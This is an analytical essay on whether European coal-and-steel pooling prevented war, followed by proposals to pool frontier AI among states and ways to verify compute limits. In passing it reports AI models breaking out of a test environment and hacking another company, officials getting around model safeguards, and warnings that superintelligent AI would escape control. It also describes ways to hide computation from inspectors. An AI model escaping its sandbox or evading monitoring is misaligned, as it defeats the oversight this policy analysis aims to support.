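| Greece and Turkey, 1974 | No | Yes | Fighting on Cyprus, near-war elsewhere |

Britain had fought Germany in two world wars and stayed out of the pool for its first twenty years, apart from a loose 1954 agreement to consult. Germany had occupied Norway for five years, and Norway never joined the Communities. Neither country came close to war with West Germany, so pooling was not a general requirement for peace with the Germans.

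Pooling might still have been necessary for France. Britain and Norway had no land border with West Germany, no rival claim to the Saar and much less reason to worry about Ruhr coke. Their quarrels with Germany were easier to end, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the table makes it appear.

The conflict between Greece and Turkey counts against the American explanation, because it shows that common membership of an American alliance does not guarantee peace. Both countries joined NATO in 1952. In July 1974 Greek officers, backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew the president of Cyprus, and five days later Turkey invaded the island. Greece mobilised, and Greek and Turkish soldiers fought each other on Cyprus, though a general war did not follow. Greece then withdrew its forces from NATO's command until 1980.

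Trachtenberg's argument can survive this in a narrower form. Greece and Turkey could use their armies as they liked, but West Germany could not. On this view, West Germany's dependence protected France more than the alliance treaty did. After France left NATO's integrated command in 1966, its relations with West Germany remained peaceful, which fits this view.

Neither explanation fits Austria especially well. It was neutral, with no American guarantee and no share in the pool, yet it had no trouble with West Germany. Perhaps the West Germans did not want to attack anybody. Germany's change from dictatorship to a democracy that had given up conquest would explain every German row in the table. It would also fit a finding in *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) that strong trade goes with fewer military disputes when both countries are democracies, and that the link is weak or almost absent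 otherwise.

None of this evidence separates the pool's effect from the alliance's within the Six, because all six countries belonged to both from 1955. The ideal test would be two countries with an active dispute that shared the pool but not the alliance. Ireland and Britain come closest. Both joined the Communities in 1973, at the height of the violence in Northern Ireland, and Ireland stayed out of NATO. But Ireland was far too weak to fight Britain, so their peace shows very little about whether pooling prevents war.

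### What happens across many countries

Economists and political scientists have tried to overcome the small number of cases by studying every pair of countries with available data. They usually count "militarised disputes", which include shows of force and limited clashes, because full wars between states are rare. *Trade in the shadow of war* (Thoenig, 2024) reports fewer than 150 interstate wars since 1815, using the usual definition of at least 1,000 military deaths.

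Mathias Thoenig, an economist, wrote one of the main studies with Philippe Martin and Thierry Mayer in 2008. They studied pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000, counting each pair in each year as one observation. Their preferred estimate covered about 224,000 observations, of which only 0.55 percent involved a dispute. To reduce the risk that disputes were affecting trade, they used trade figures from four years earlier. They also allowed for distance, alliances, democracy and votes at the United Nations.

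They found that trade between two countries lowered the risk of a dispute between them, while trade with other countries raised it. For countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart, the modelled chance of a dispute in 2000 was 4.46 percent. If the two countries' trade with each other had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 4.81 percent. Thirty years of growth in mutual trade, which rose by 154 percent for the typical nearby pair, therefore lowered the risk by about a fourteenth. Growth in trade with other countries had a larger effect, presumably because a country with many other suppliers loses less by breaking with one neighbour. If that trade had stayed at its 1970 level, the chance would have been 3.41 percent.

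In this model, the cheap American coal that eased French fears of German dominance also made a break with West Germany less costly, and so slightly more likely.

The benefit of mutual trade is also the less certain of the two results. When the three economists compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They attributed this to poor trade data on countries in conflict.

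Thoenig has since built a model that puts a figure on individual pairs. Two governments bargain over a dispute, and neither knows exactly how much the other would lose by fighting. They are certain to settle if their combined losses exceed this uncertainty:

gap = uncertainty − (first country's loss + second country's loss)

If the gap is zero or less, the two countries always settle. Thoenig sets the uncertainty at 16.3 percent of consumption. On 2018 trade figures, war would have cost France 13.9 percent and Germany 9 percent, so the gap is 16.3 − 22.9 = −6.6, and war does not occur in the model. Greece and Turkey trade far less with each other and would have lost 6 and 6.1 percent, which leaves a gap of about 4 and a 54 percent chance of settling any serious dispute.

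The model assumes that neither government cares about peace or war for its own sake. It also uses trade that France and Germany built up over six decades of peace, so it cannot show what kept them from fighting in 1955. For the same year, 2018, it gave Russia and Ukraine a 94 percent chance of settling, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion four years later.

### Blocs, customs unions and institutions

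The pool was a treaty with institutions, so studies of trade agreements come closer to it than studies of trade alone. In *Trade Blocs, Trade Flows, and International Conflict* (2000), Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse found that pairs of countries in the same trade bloc were less prone to military disputes than other pairs, and that trade did more to prevent conflict inside a bloc than outside one. Mansfield discussed a related study of blocs from 1950 to 1985 in Ohio State University's *Trade agreements help prevent military conflicts, study shows*. He explained that members settle their quarrels to protect the gains they expect from the agreement.

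These studies group loose free trade areas with close unions. Vicard (2012), in *Trade, conflict, and political integration*, separated them. He classed customs unions and common markets as deep agreements, and free trade areas and partial deals as shallow ones, and looked at how often disputes turned into war between 1950 and 1991. Shallow agreements made no difference, but deep ones cut the chance that a dispute would turn into war by about two thirds. If one dispute in ten would otherwise have ended in war, roughly one in thirty would under a deep agreement.

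Vicard got this result after allowing for trade between the two countries, which had no significant effect of its own. That points to the institutions rather than trade. Thoenig suggests that ministers and officials who meet regularly learn what the other side will and will not accept, which would reduce the uncertainty in his formula. If that uncertainty fell from 16.3 to 12 percent, even Greece and Turkey would be certain to settle under the formula, without any increase in trade.

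This is the best general evidence in favour of the pool, but it supports a different mechanism from the one Schuman announced. Regular meetings make misjudgement less likely, but they do not make war "materially impossible", as he said pooling would. Even a weak High Authority could have reduced misjudgement in this way, so the finding is compatible with everything Alter and Steinberg report about unenforced rules.

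How far it applies to the Six is less clear. Few deep agreements existed before 1991, and the best known is the European customs union of 1958, whose members also shared an unusually strong American guarantee. A statistical control that only records whether two countries are allies would treat France and West Germany the same as Greece and Turkey. There is also at least one serious counterexample. El Salvador and Honduras went to war in July 1969 even though both belonged to the Central American Common Market, which aimed at a customs union.

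### Which came first?

All these studies have to deal with reverse causation, because governments that expect peace are more willing to trade and to sign treaties. Suppose two countries quietly settle their quarrel in 1949, open their markets in 1952 and never fight again. In the data, trade rises and peace follows, even if the trade did nothing to cause it. Using trade figures from four years earlier does not solve this, because the governments already expected peace by then.

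Researchers have disputed for decades whether trade reduces conflict. As *Trade, Political Distance and the World Trade Organization* (2025) recounts, Keshk, Pollins and Reuveny estimated the effects of trade and conflict on each other simultaneously in 2004, and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not measurably reduce conflict. In 2010 Hegre, Oneal and Russett used more data and different specifications, and found that trade did reduce conflict.

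*The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convincing answer so far, because it looks for changes in trade that politics did not cause. Its data cover pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014, when air freight became much cheaper. This helped some pairs far more than others. Goods from Lithuania to Iraq travel 14,000 kilometres by sea but under 3,000 by the direct air route. Germany and Norway already had a short sea route, so they gained little. No government chose these distances, so the extra trade between pairs like Lithuania and Iraq can't simply reflect good relations.

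CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article that one of the study's authors co-wrote for the Washington think tank, gives the main result. When trade between two countries doubled, the chance of a military conflict between them fell by roughly 30 percent. Governments also became less likely to regard each other as enemies. The researchers found the same effect when they studied the opening of Soviet airspace in 1985, which suddenly shortened flights between Western Europe and East Asia.

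That is a much larger effect than the one in the 2008 study. It would imply that a 154 percent rise in trade cuts risk by nearly 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in the earlier estimate. The newer design deserves more weight because it deals better with reverse causation, but it draws on pairs of countries with long detours by sea. France and West Germany were very different from those pairs because they shared a border and a river.

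Even if the 30 percent figure held for them, it would be weak evidence that the Coal and Steel Community made war less likely. The pool would first have had to increase trade, and Diebold found little sign that it changed the pattern of trade even in coal and steel. The case is much stronger for the general common market of 1958.

The order of events in Europe also favours the American explanation. The North Atlantic Treaty was signed in April 1949, thirteen months before Schuman's offer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Free Trade Can't Bring Peace* argues that the treaty's security guarantee made integration possible, because France and Britain had resisted earlier American plans for integration, arguing that a country without protection had to be self-sufficient. The CSIS article cites an estimate that NATO membership raises trade between two countries by 12 to 27 percent in the long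 run. The apparent link between trade and peace may therefore exist partly because security increases trade.

However, Vicard also found that countries involved in many disputes were more likely to sign deep agreements and less likely to sign shallow ones. One would expect the opposite if governments mainly formed customs unions with partners they already trusted. This makes it harder to dismiss his two-thirds figure as a result of countries already being friendly.

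The statistics moderately support the idea that integration reduces conflict, but the evidence is stronger for institutions and general trade than for control of a war industry. To reach a firmer conclusion about the pool, researchers would need a change that pushed some pairs of countries but not others into common institutions, for reasons unrelated to the countries' relations with each other. Nobody has found one for Western Europe in the 1950s.

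### French and German opinion

Changing people's loyalties was the slowest of the four routes to peace, and the one on which pooling had the least visible effect. In the full title of *French public opinion from the 'revival' of European integration* (2007), Manigand and Dulphy describe French opinion in the years before the Rome treaties as "between disengagement and indifference". People who hardly noticed the Community are unlikely to have changed their minds about Germans because of it.

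In *German Public Opinion and the European Coal and Steel Community* (1959), the sociologist Louis Kriesberg traced West German opinion from 1950 to 1956 and asked whether experience of the Community had changed how Germans judged it. But a German could approve of the Community because it ended the controls on the Ruhr and still distrust the French.

Surveys that the American government commissioned in the 1950s usually found that more people supported uniting Western Europe than opposed it in each of France, West Germany and Britain. Britain had refused to join the Coal and Steel Community, so support evidently did not depend on living under the High Authority.

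The October 1955 vote in the Saar is better evidence than a poll. The territory's people lived from coal and steel and had been in the pool from the start. Haas had expected people in these industries to be among the first to shift some of their loyalty away from the nation, but 67.7 percent of Saar voters rejected a European status for their territory. They chose the nation, though they were not voting to leave the pool, since joining West Germany would keep them in it.

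Puchala (1970), in *Integration and Disintegration in Franco-German Relations, 1954–1965*, compared several measures and found signs of growing assimilation between French and German society, while coordination between the two governments became markedly worse. This is difficult to reconcile with Haas's theory, because if common institutions were driving integration, one would not expect the governments to draw apart as the societies grew closer.

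Prosperity, travel and a generation too young to have fought, among other things, could also have brought the French and Germans together, but French and German historians still give European integration a large part. Dokumente/Documents' *Sur la route de l'Europe* (2012) argues that the two countries mostly rebuilt their relations in the 1950s, well before their friendship treaty of 1963, and that this effort was closely tied to the European project. This claim is about the politicians and officials who built the institutions, and it is more plausible for them than for the public.

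The evidence on attitudes slightly favours the explanations that give the pool a small role. A better test would track answers to one question, such as whether people trusted the Germans, from 1949 to 1965 in France and in a country outside the pool, such as Norway. If trust rose faster in France, and fastest among the miners and steelworkers of Lorraine, that would be good evidence for Haas's argument. If it rose at the same pace in both countries, the pool probably had little effect on it.

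## Proposals to pool frontier AI among states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build these models by running huge numbers of calculations on thousands of specialised chips. This process is called a training run, and "compute" refers to the chips and the data centres that hold them. A training run produces a set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

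States could share control of frontier AI by owning data centres together, rationing chips, deciding jointly which training runs may start, or locking up the finished weights. Researchers have worked out several such plans since 2023, and they disagree most about whether the United States and China belong in the same arrangement.

### The precedents that proponents use

Many writers on international AI institutions start from the IAEA. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists many who discuss it as a model and others who look to civil aviation, climate science or CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens write that AI scientists in Europe have been calling for a "CERN for AI" for nearly ten years, and that the Commission's own initiatives fall far short of one. Tan,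 Jackson and colleagues, in *Airbus for AI* (2025), prefer the European aircraft maker as a model for mid-sized countries. The Trustless Computing Association's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* calls for a global body like the one the United States proposed in 1946 to control all dangerous nuclear research and plants.

None of the plans described below is modeled on the Schuman Plan, the Coal and Steel Community or Euratom. Someone may have worked out the comparison elsewhere, perhaps in French or German.

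CERN is the favourite precedent for these proposals, but Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that rivals can work there side by side because its science has little military use. Frontier AI, by contrast, is arguably a strategic asset, and spies would try hard to steal it.

### A project with an American majority

One of the most detailed plans is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026), which includes a draft treaty. Under the plan, a group of governments would together build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications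 network.

The nine founders would be the five English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would contribute money in exchange for shares and stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty requires permission for any training run above 10²⁷ calculations. The project would hire one or more existing companies to do the work, and would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be.

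Votes under the plan would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would be reserved for all countries in good standing, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as what principles the AI should follow, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight.

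The draft treaty includes the plan's two-thirds vote but omits its requirement that the founders separately agree. It also lets companies own shares without voting. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares weren't counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could make even major decisions alone. MacAskill plainly doesn't intend this, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but the limit on American power depends heavily on the omitted requirement. In the coal and steel Council, neither France nor West Germany could pass anything alone.

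MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project once it has AGI. Half the computing power would be in America and half in other founders' territory, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold one part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Splitting the weights would protect a stored model better than a running one, because a data centre probably needs the weights in usable form to run the model. The kill switches would then be the main safeguard, but the American government would have physical control of the sites in America.

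China could buy in as an ordinary member. MacAskill assumes that the United States would reject it as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make Chinese membership more likely. Non-members that refrain from training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. The members would exclude all other countries from trade in AI.

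MacAskill thinks allies could persuade the United States to accept limits by sharing the cost, supplying talent and giving American buyers priority for chips. They could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. MacAskill admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed AGI was close. The limits are also deliberately few. In Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), other countries would have real influence over a small number of decisions while the United States would "call the shots day to day".

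Belfield had proposed something similar in 2024, with the American government, its allies and the leading Western companies as partners. Belfield's precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with several allies, grouped in tiers by how much each paid. Belfield calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". Rivals would instead come under an inspection agency, and countries that had not adopted certified rules for frontier AI could not import the best chips. The last of the proposal's five phases is an agreement with adversaries about the project itself.

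### A civilian project that starts with security

Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, set out a more open version in 2024. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants a civilian project that companies and countries join gradually and that in the end includes everyone. The members would share different things at each step:

1. They design and build highly secure chips and data centres. At this stage companies might share a site, its power supply and its guards while keeping their own chips.
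2. They pool safety research, attack each other's models to find weaknesses, and agree on tests that a model must pass before anyone makes it more powerful.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and methods they had kept secret, and build systems well beyond human intelligence.
4. They spread the benefits, through remote access, weaker models that others can run themselves, or direct work on problems such as disease.

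The main point of the plan is the order of its steps. Brundage expects that reckless outsiders would soon steal the members' most powerful methods if the members pooled those first.

Participants could increase their commitments gradually. One company might offer 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 percent. Governments could sign promises that take effect only when enough others have signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning. Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and US intelligence partners would join early, and there would be some kind of partnership with the European Union. Members would soon have to address China's role. If the first step is open and goes well, Brundage sees a serious possibility that both the United States and China would take part.

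The plan is vaguer about who decides. Brundage suggests public consultation, wider consent for riskier decisions, and leaving some choices to randomly chosen people, who would have no company or country to favour. Brundage is also unsure whether governments should keep military work outside the project, under separate arms-control rules, or whether the project should drop its civilian character and develop defensive weapons too. In 1956 Monnet's committee proposed that Euratom be exclusively peaceful, but France would not accept this.

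### Mid-sized states on their own

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes pooling AI development without the United States or China. It is meant for countries that have good researchers and some computing power, but not enough of either to build frontier models alone. By its figures, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. A country risks losing access to American or Chinese models if it relies on them, and falling behind economically and militarily if it avoids them.

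These countries would pool compute, talent and data, and share the resulting models. Researchers would work together at a few core sites, and data centres elsewhere could contribute. Managers would be free to run the project under the oversight of member governments, but the blueprint leaves voting rules to the founders. The 29 authors, who include the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, think the members could attract a large share of the world's leading researchers. Of the hundred most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count makes recruitment look easier than it would be, because it includes foreigners who have settled in American laboratories and may not want to leave. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a similar EU-wide scheme, with a single centre for researchers, up to five for computing, and room for like-minded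 partners outside the Union.

The danger of losing access soon became real. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount in *Access is Not Safety* that the American company Anthropic opened a cybersecurity programme to Europe in June 2026, and the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO gained access to its model Claude Mythos 5. Mythos could find flaws in important software, which helps both attackers and defenders. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using Mythos and a more limited model, Fable 5.

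The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and Anthropic switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic said the government had not told it what the security concerns were, and called the order a "misunderstanding" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

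Sophia Hatz, who had helped write the blueprint, and Rafael Andersson Lipcsey used the episode that August to argue for a partnership. Their first argument was that Europe's strongest cyber defence came from a private company under a licence that a foreign government could revoke at will. Their second was about safety. In July OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another company, and Mythos 5 had behaved alarmingly in British cyber tests. A country that only buys access has no influence over how companies train and test such systems. A partnership would give its members that influence, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey conceded that it would not automatically be more careful.

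The June order is good evidence that access can disappear overnight, but weaker evidence that Washington wants to use access against its allies. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot*, an essay written within days of the order, that the administration was acting on a domestic worry about cybersecurity, chose export controls because they worked fastest, and hardly considered the allies. American customers also lost access to the models.

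A partnership would also still depend on American chips, as the blueprint acknowledges. This is a milder dependence than relying on a model that a company runs for others, because installed chips keep working after an export ban, while the company can switch off its model in an afternoon. But a project trying to stay at the frontier would need new chips every year.

Anton Leicht, who is sceptical of the idea, estimated that it would cost about $500 billion over four years. Of that, $275–300 billion would go on data centres and some three million advanced chips. Staff would cost $65 billion, because the project would have to match American pay in cash. Another $80 billion would pay for cheaper electricity and payments to the regions that host data centres, to keep the support of voters and industries. Leicht calls this "a package of bribes". Most of the rest would go on buying European AI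 companies, renting compute in the meantime and expanding the power supply.

The blueprint gives much smaller numbers, projecting that in 2028 a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and a leading training run $6.6 billion. Leicht's compute budget alone is about fourteen times the price of that cluster. Much of the difference arises because the blueprint prices one cluster and one run, while Leicht includes years of experiments and the AI agents that now do much of a laboratory's work. Leicht warns that the larger estimates could be well off, but they are closer to the cost of staying at the frontier.

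Abecassis and colleagues hope to spend less by choosing promising methods instead of matching American scale. Leicht doubts this will work, because a laboratory with more chips and researchers is more likely to find a new method first. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey put more weight on techniques that let data centres in different countries work on one training run. These techniques would help Europe combine its computing power, which Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate at roughly a tenth of America's, but would not increase it. Nobody has yet shown that the newest of these techniques work at the scale of the largest models.

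### An agreement to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California wants the United States and China to cooperate more closely than any of these plans would require, but to halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI much smarter than people would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. (This is David Abecassis, not the Adrien Abecassis of the blueprint.) The paper proposes postponing such AI until researchers know how to make it safe, which might take decades.

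An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. No one could carry out a training run above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough to have ruled out training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of 2025 that took about four times as much. Existing models could stay in use, but anyone whose chips together exceeded the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would track down the chips already in circulation.

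The agreement would also ban some AI research, because limits on chips would fail if training methods kept improving. Its drafters regret the ban but consider it necessary. They cite an estimate that better methods reduce the number of calculations needed for a given ability by two thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

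Under this proposal, the two powers would pool the authority to forbid and inspect. They would not build a model together, although Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the halt. *The Coalition* (2025), by their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the arrangement to wartime alliances such as that of the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Hitler. It acknowledges that such coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and that many people do not yet see the threat from AI clearly.

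| Proposal | What states would share | Who joins | Who decides | United States and China together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Training runs, data centres, weights, profits | Nine founders, then others who buy shares | The United States alone on ordinary matters, with other founders on major ones | Possible, with China as a lesser member |
| Belfield | Money, data centres, training runs | The United States, its allies and companies | Partners jointly, under American leadership | No |
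| Brundage | Security and safety work, later computing power and methods | American allies early, eventually everyone | Unsettled, with wider consent for riskier steps | Yes, in time |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Compute, talent, data, models | Mid-sized states | Managers under the members' oversight | Neither joins |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training, control of chips, inspection | As many states as possible | A council that starts with the United States and China | Yes, from the start |

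### Concentrated power and slow decisions

A single frontier project would have no competitor to check it, and whoever controlled it could end up controlling governments. Brundage warns that a badly designed project could make the concentration of power much worse, and MacAskill counts this risk among the main reasons for hesitating.

Brundage replies that where a technology is built and who controls it are separate questions. Many countries jointly run CERN's machines, and governments require electricity monopolies to serve everyone. MacAskill adds that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because every member fears being pushed aside by the others and will demand checks. Both replies are persuasive when the alternative is a purely American government project, but less so when it is several regulated companies competing with each other,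 where nobody has a monopoly to abuse. MacAskill concedes that the comparison with private development is the harder one.

Checks take time, though, and AI develops quickly. The F-35, which Belfield cites as a precedent, became notorious for delays and rising costs. Brundage foresees a subtler problem, in which a member with its own secret programme votes to slow the joint one while it catches up.

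The planners mostly respond by giving one party broad freedom to act. MacAskill would give it to the United States. Abecassis and colleagues would give it to the project's managers, as would Leicht, who would keep government envoys entirely out of the technical work. This would probably speed up the work, but each proposal gives up some of the shared control that was supposed to make the project safer than a national one.

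### Secrets and rivals outside

Each additional member adds people who could leak secrets. Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than a private company. In 2024, Belfield noted that no AI company could yet reliably stop organised criminals or disloyal employees, let alone a foreign state.

Splitting up the encrypted weights, as MacAskill suggests, makes them harder to steal but does not protect the methods, which researchers carry in their heads. Urenco lost its centrifuge designs in much the same way. Brundage would divide the methods among teams so that one defector could reveal only part of them, but worries that too much secrecy would destroy the trust that holds the members together. Leicht wants the mid-sized states to benefit from such leaks by hiring former employees of the American laboratories, who would bring their old employers' techniques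 with them, and expects that opportunity to end soon.

China might overtake a slow joint project that excludes it. But Brundage thinks a pool of most of the world's best engineers would waste less effort and absorb more ideas than it let out, and MacAskill relies on much larger training runs to keep the project ahead. With a big enough lead, the members could pause for safety, perhaps for months at a time.

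Scher and colleagues think months would be far too short. Sharing a training run would not teach governments how to make the resulting AI safe, and nobody else knows how either. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, so a halt has to include both countries and eventually everyone. Their plan is the most vulnerable to cheating, because one hidden data centre could defeat it. To prevent this, they propose inspections, whistleblowing, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt the offender's project. They also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign. Their plan would require governments to become much more afraid of the technology than of each other, while MacAskill's would require only part of that change.

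The United States might be the most dangerous outsider for a partnership of mid-sized states. It could withhold chips, or offer one member data centres and an exemption from export controls in return for leaving. Leicht suspects that Britain, Japan and South Korea would not reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. To discourage departures, members would commit most of their money irrevocably. If the United States cut off chips, members would stop supplying the Dutch machines that American chip companies need. Leicht calls this a highly risky bet, since it would use up Europe's best bargaining tool on a single project, and expects governments to settle for negotiating access to American models.

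## Which conditions of the European pools hold for frontier AI

The European pools depended on four conditions that their founders had not created. Armies needed the pooled industries, outsiders could inspect them, France and West Germany each wanted something from the other, and a stronger country, the United States, protected both. Some of these conditions hold for frontier AI, but fewer hold between the United States and China than between the United States and its allies.

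### Chips as a bottleneck

Chips are the best candidate for the role that coal and steel played. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs data centers that use a lot of power. Sellers can withhold advanced chips from a buyer. And computation can be counted, so a treaty can limit it. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made reasonably advanced chips, far fewer than the mines and mills the High Authority had to watch. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated production of the most advanced chips.

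The European pool contained both the Ruhr's coal and Lorraine's ore. TSMC's main factories, however, are in Taiwan and use Dutch machines, so a pool of the United States and China would share the use of chips without controlling how many were made. An American pool with the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be more like the European one.

Controlling chips also does much less to contain a model that already exists than to limit who can build the next frontier model. A thief who copied the plans of a steel mill still needed ore and coke to make steel, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A developer could also train a large model above a legal limit, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one below the limit. Adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the original. Companies have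 also trained models on chips spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections, though these models were far smaller than frontier models and the method may not keep pace with the frontier.

### Accounting for uranium and accounting for compute

Inspectors could account for chips much as Euratom's inspectors account for uranium. A registry would give every advanced chip a number and track it from the factory to the scrapyard, and inspectors would visit data centres to check the stock. Chips could also show roughly where they are by answering coded messages from servers at known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

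Knowing where the chips are does not tell inspectors what the chips have done. Uranium that leaves a plant has to go somewhere, but a calculation leaves nothing behind to weigh. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and runs them for 30 days at 40 percent of capacity:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁵ calculations

If the inspectors' estimate is off by 5 percent, the operator could hide 5 × 10²³ calculations, fifty times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. An operator could also split up a training run. RAND, an American research organisation, calculated that the training of BLOOM, an earlier language model, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs.

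Ansari rates 20 tools by how close they are to use. These bear most on a treaty:

| Tool | What it would do | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Check that declared chips are there | Usable now | Inspectors cannot be everywhere |
| Power monitoring | Reveal large computing sites | Usable now, roughly | Cannot tell AI from climate modelling |
| Chip registry | Record who has each chip | A few years of engineering at most | Smuggling |
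| Location checks | Show roughly where a chip is | The same | A well-equipped government might fake replies |
| Meters inside chips | Count calculations | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Training records that inspectors can partly re-run | Confirm how a developer trained a model | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |
| Off-switches inside chips | Stop chips without a valid licence | Needs research | New chips take years to replace old ones |
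| Joint approval of training runs by several governments | Prevent any one of them from acting alone | Speculative | No prototype |

The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years to get them into enough data centres. Governments can impose such meters only while a few companies make the chips, and Ansari thinks this power could fade between about 2032 and 2036. Governments might therefore lose the power to require the meters at about the time they are ready to use.

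The meters would not have to be perfect. A government could take a few chips apart in a laboratory and disable their meters, but it could hardly do so to many thousands without leaving evidence. Ansari therefore suggests that tampering should be detectable, as it is with a seal on a container of nuclear fuel. That seems a sensible standard for declared data centres, but it does not address hidden ones, and hidden facilities were also the weak point of Euratom's accounts. It also does not address secret flaws in the meters. American companies design most of the leading chips, so Chinese officials would have to trust American meters.

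### If military AI is exempt

Euratom's defence exemption was tolerable because France was the only one of the Six with a bomb programme to hide. In a pool of the United States and China, both main members would have military programmes to hide, and each would exempt the work the other most wanted to see.

The military exemption would also be harder to limit for AI. Plutonium has to go to a weapons plant before it becomes a warhead, but a model that writes business software can also help plan air strikes, with the same weights in the same data centre. If a government may declare any data centre military, it can move a forbidden training run to an exempt one.

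Members could still agree to count every chip and inspect only the civilian ones. Suppose the registry showed five million chips in a country whose government declared one million of them military. The other members would know how many chips they could not inspect, and would notice if that number rose to three million. Countries without a frontier programme could allow inspection of everything, as West Germany did.

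Arms control offers a stricter precedent because it deals with the weapons themselves. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, let each country keep inspectors at certain of the other's sites around the clock to check every vehicle large enough to hide a banned item. The two countries ran the inspections themselves, without a supranational authority. Such access lasts only as long as both governments want it. Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty, New START, in August 2022, and suspended its participation six months later over Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could properly check the other's compliance any longer.

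With military AI exempt, a Chinese-American pool would give each government little more than a count of the other's chips. That is more than either has now, but less than Euratom gave West Germany's neighbours.

### What each side could gain

In 1950 France expected to lose its controls over West Germany, and Monnet proposed exchanging them for common rules while they were still worth something. American limits on chip exports are the nearest equivalent today. The best American AI chip China could buy under licence in November 2026 was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier model, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That month the US Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power.

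China could gain better chips, an end to controls that single it out, and a vote on rules that others now make. Forethought's draft treaty, for example, would let any member buy frontier chips. The United States could gain a way to monitor Chinese data centres and a limit on Chinese training runs, so it could slow its own runs without being overtaken.

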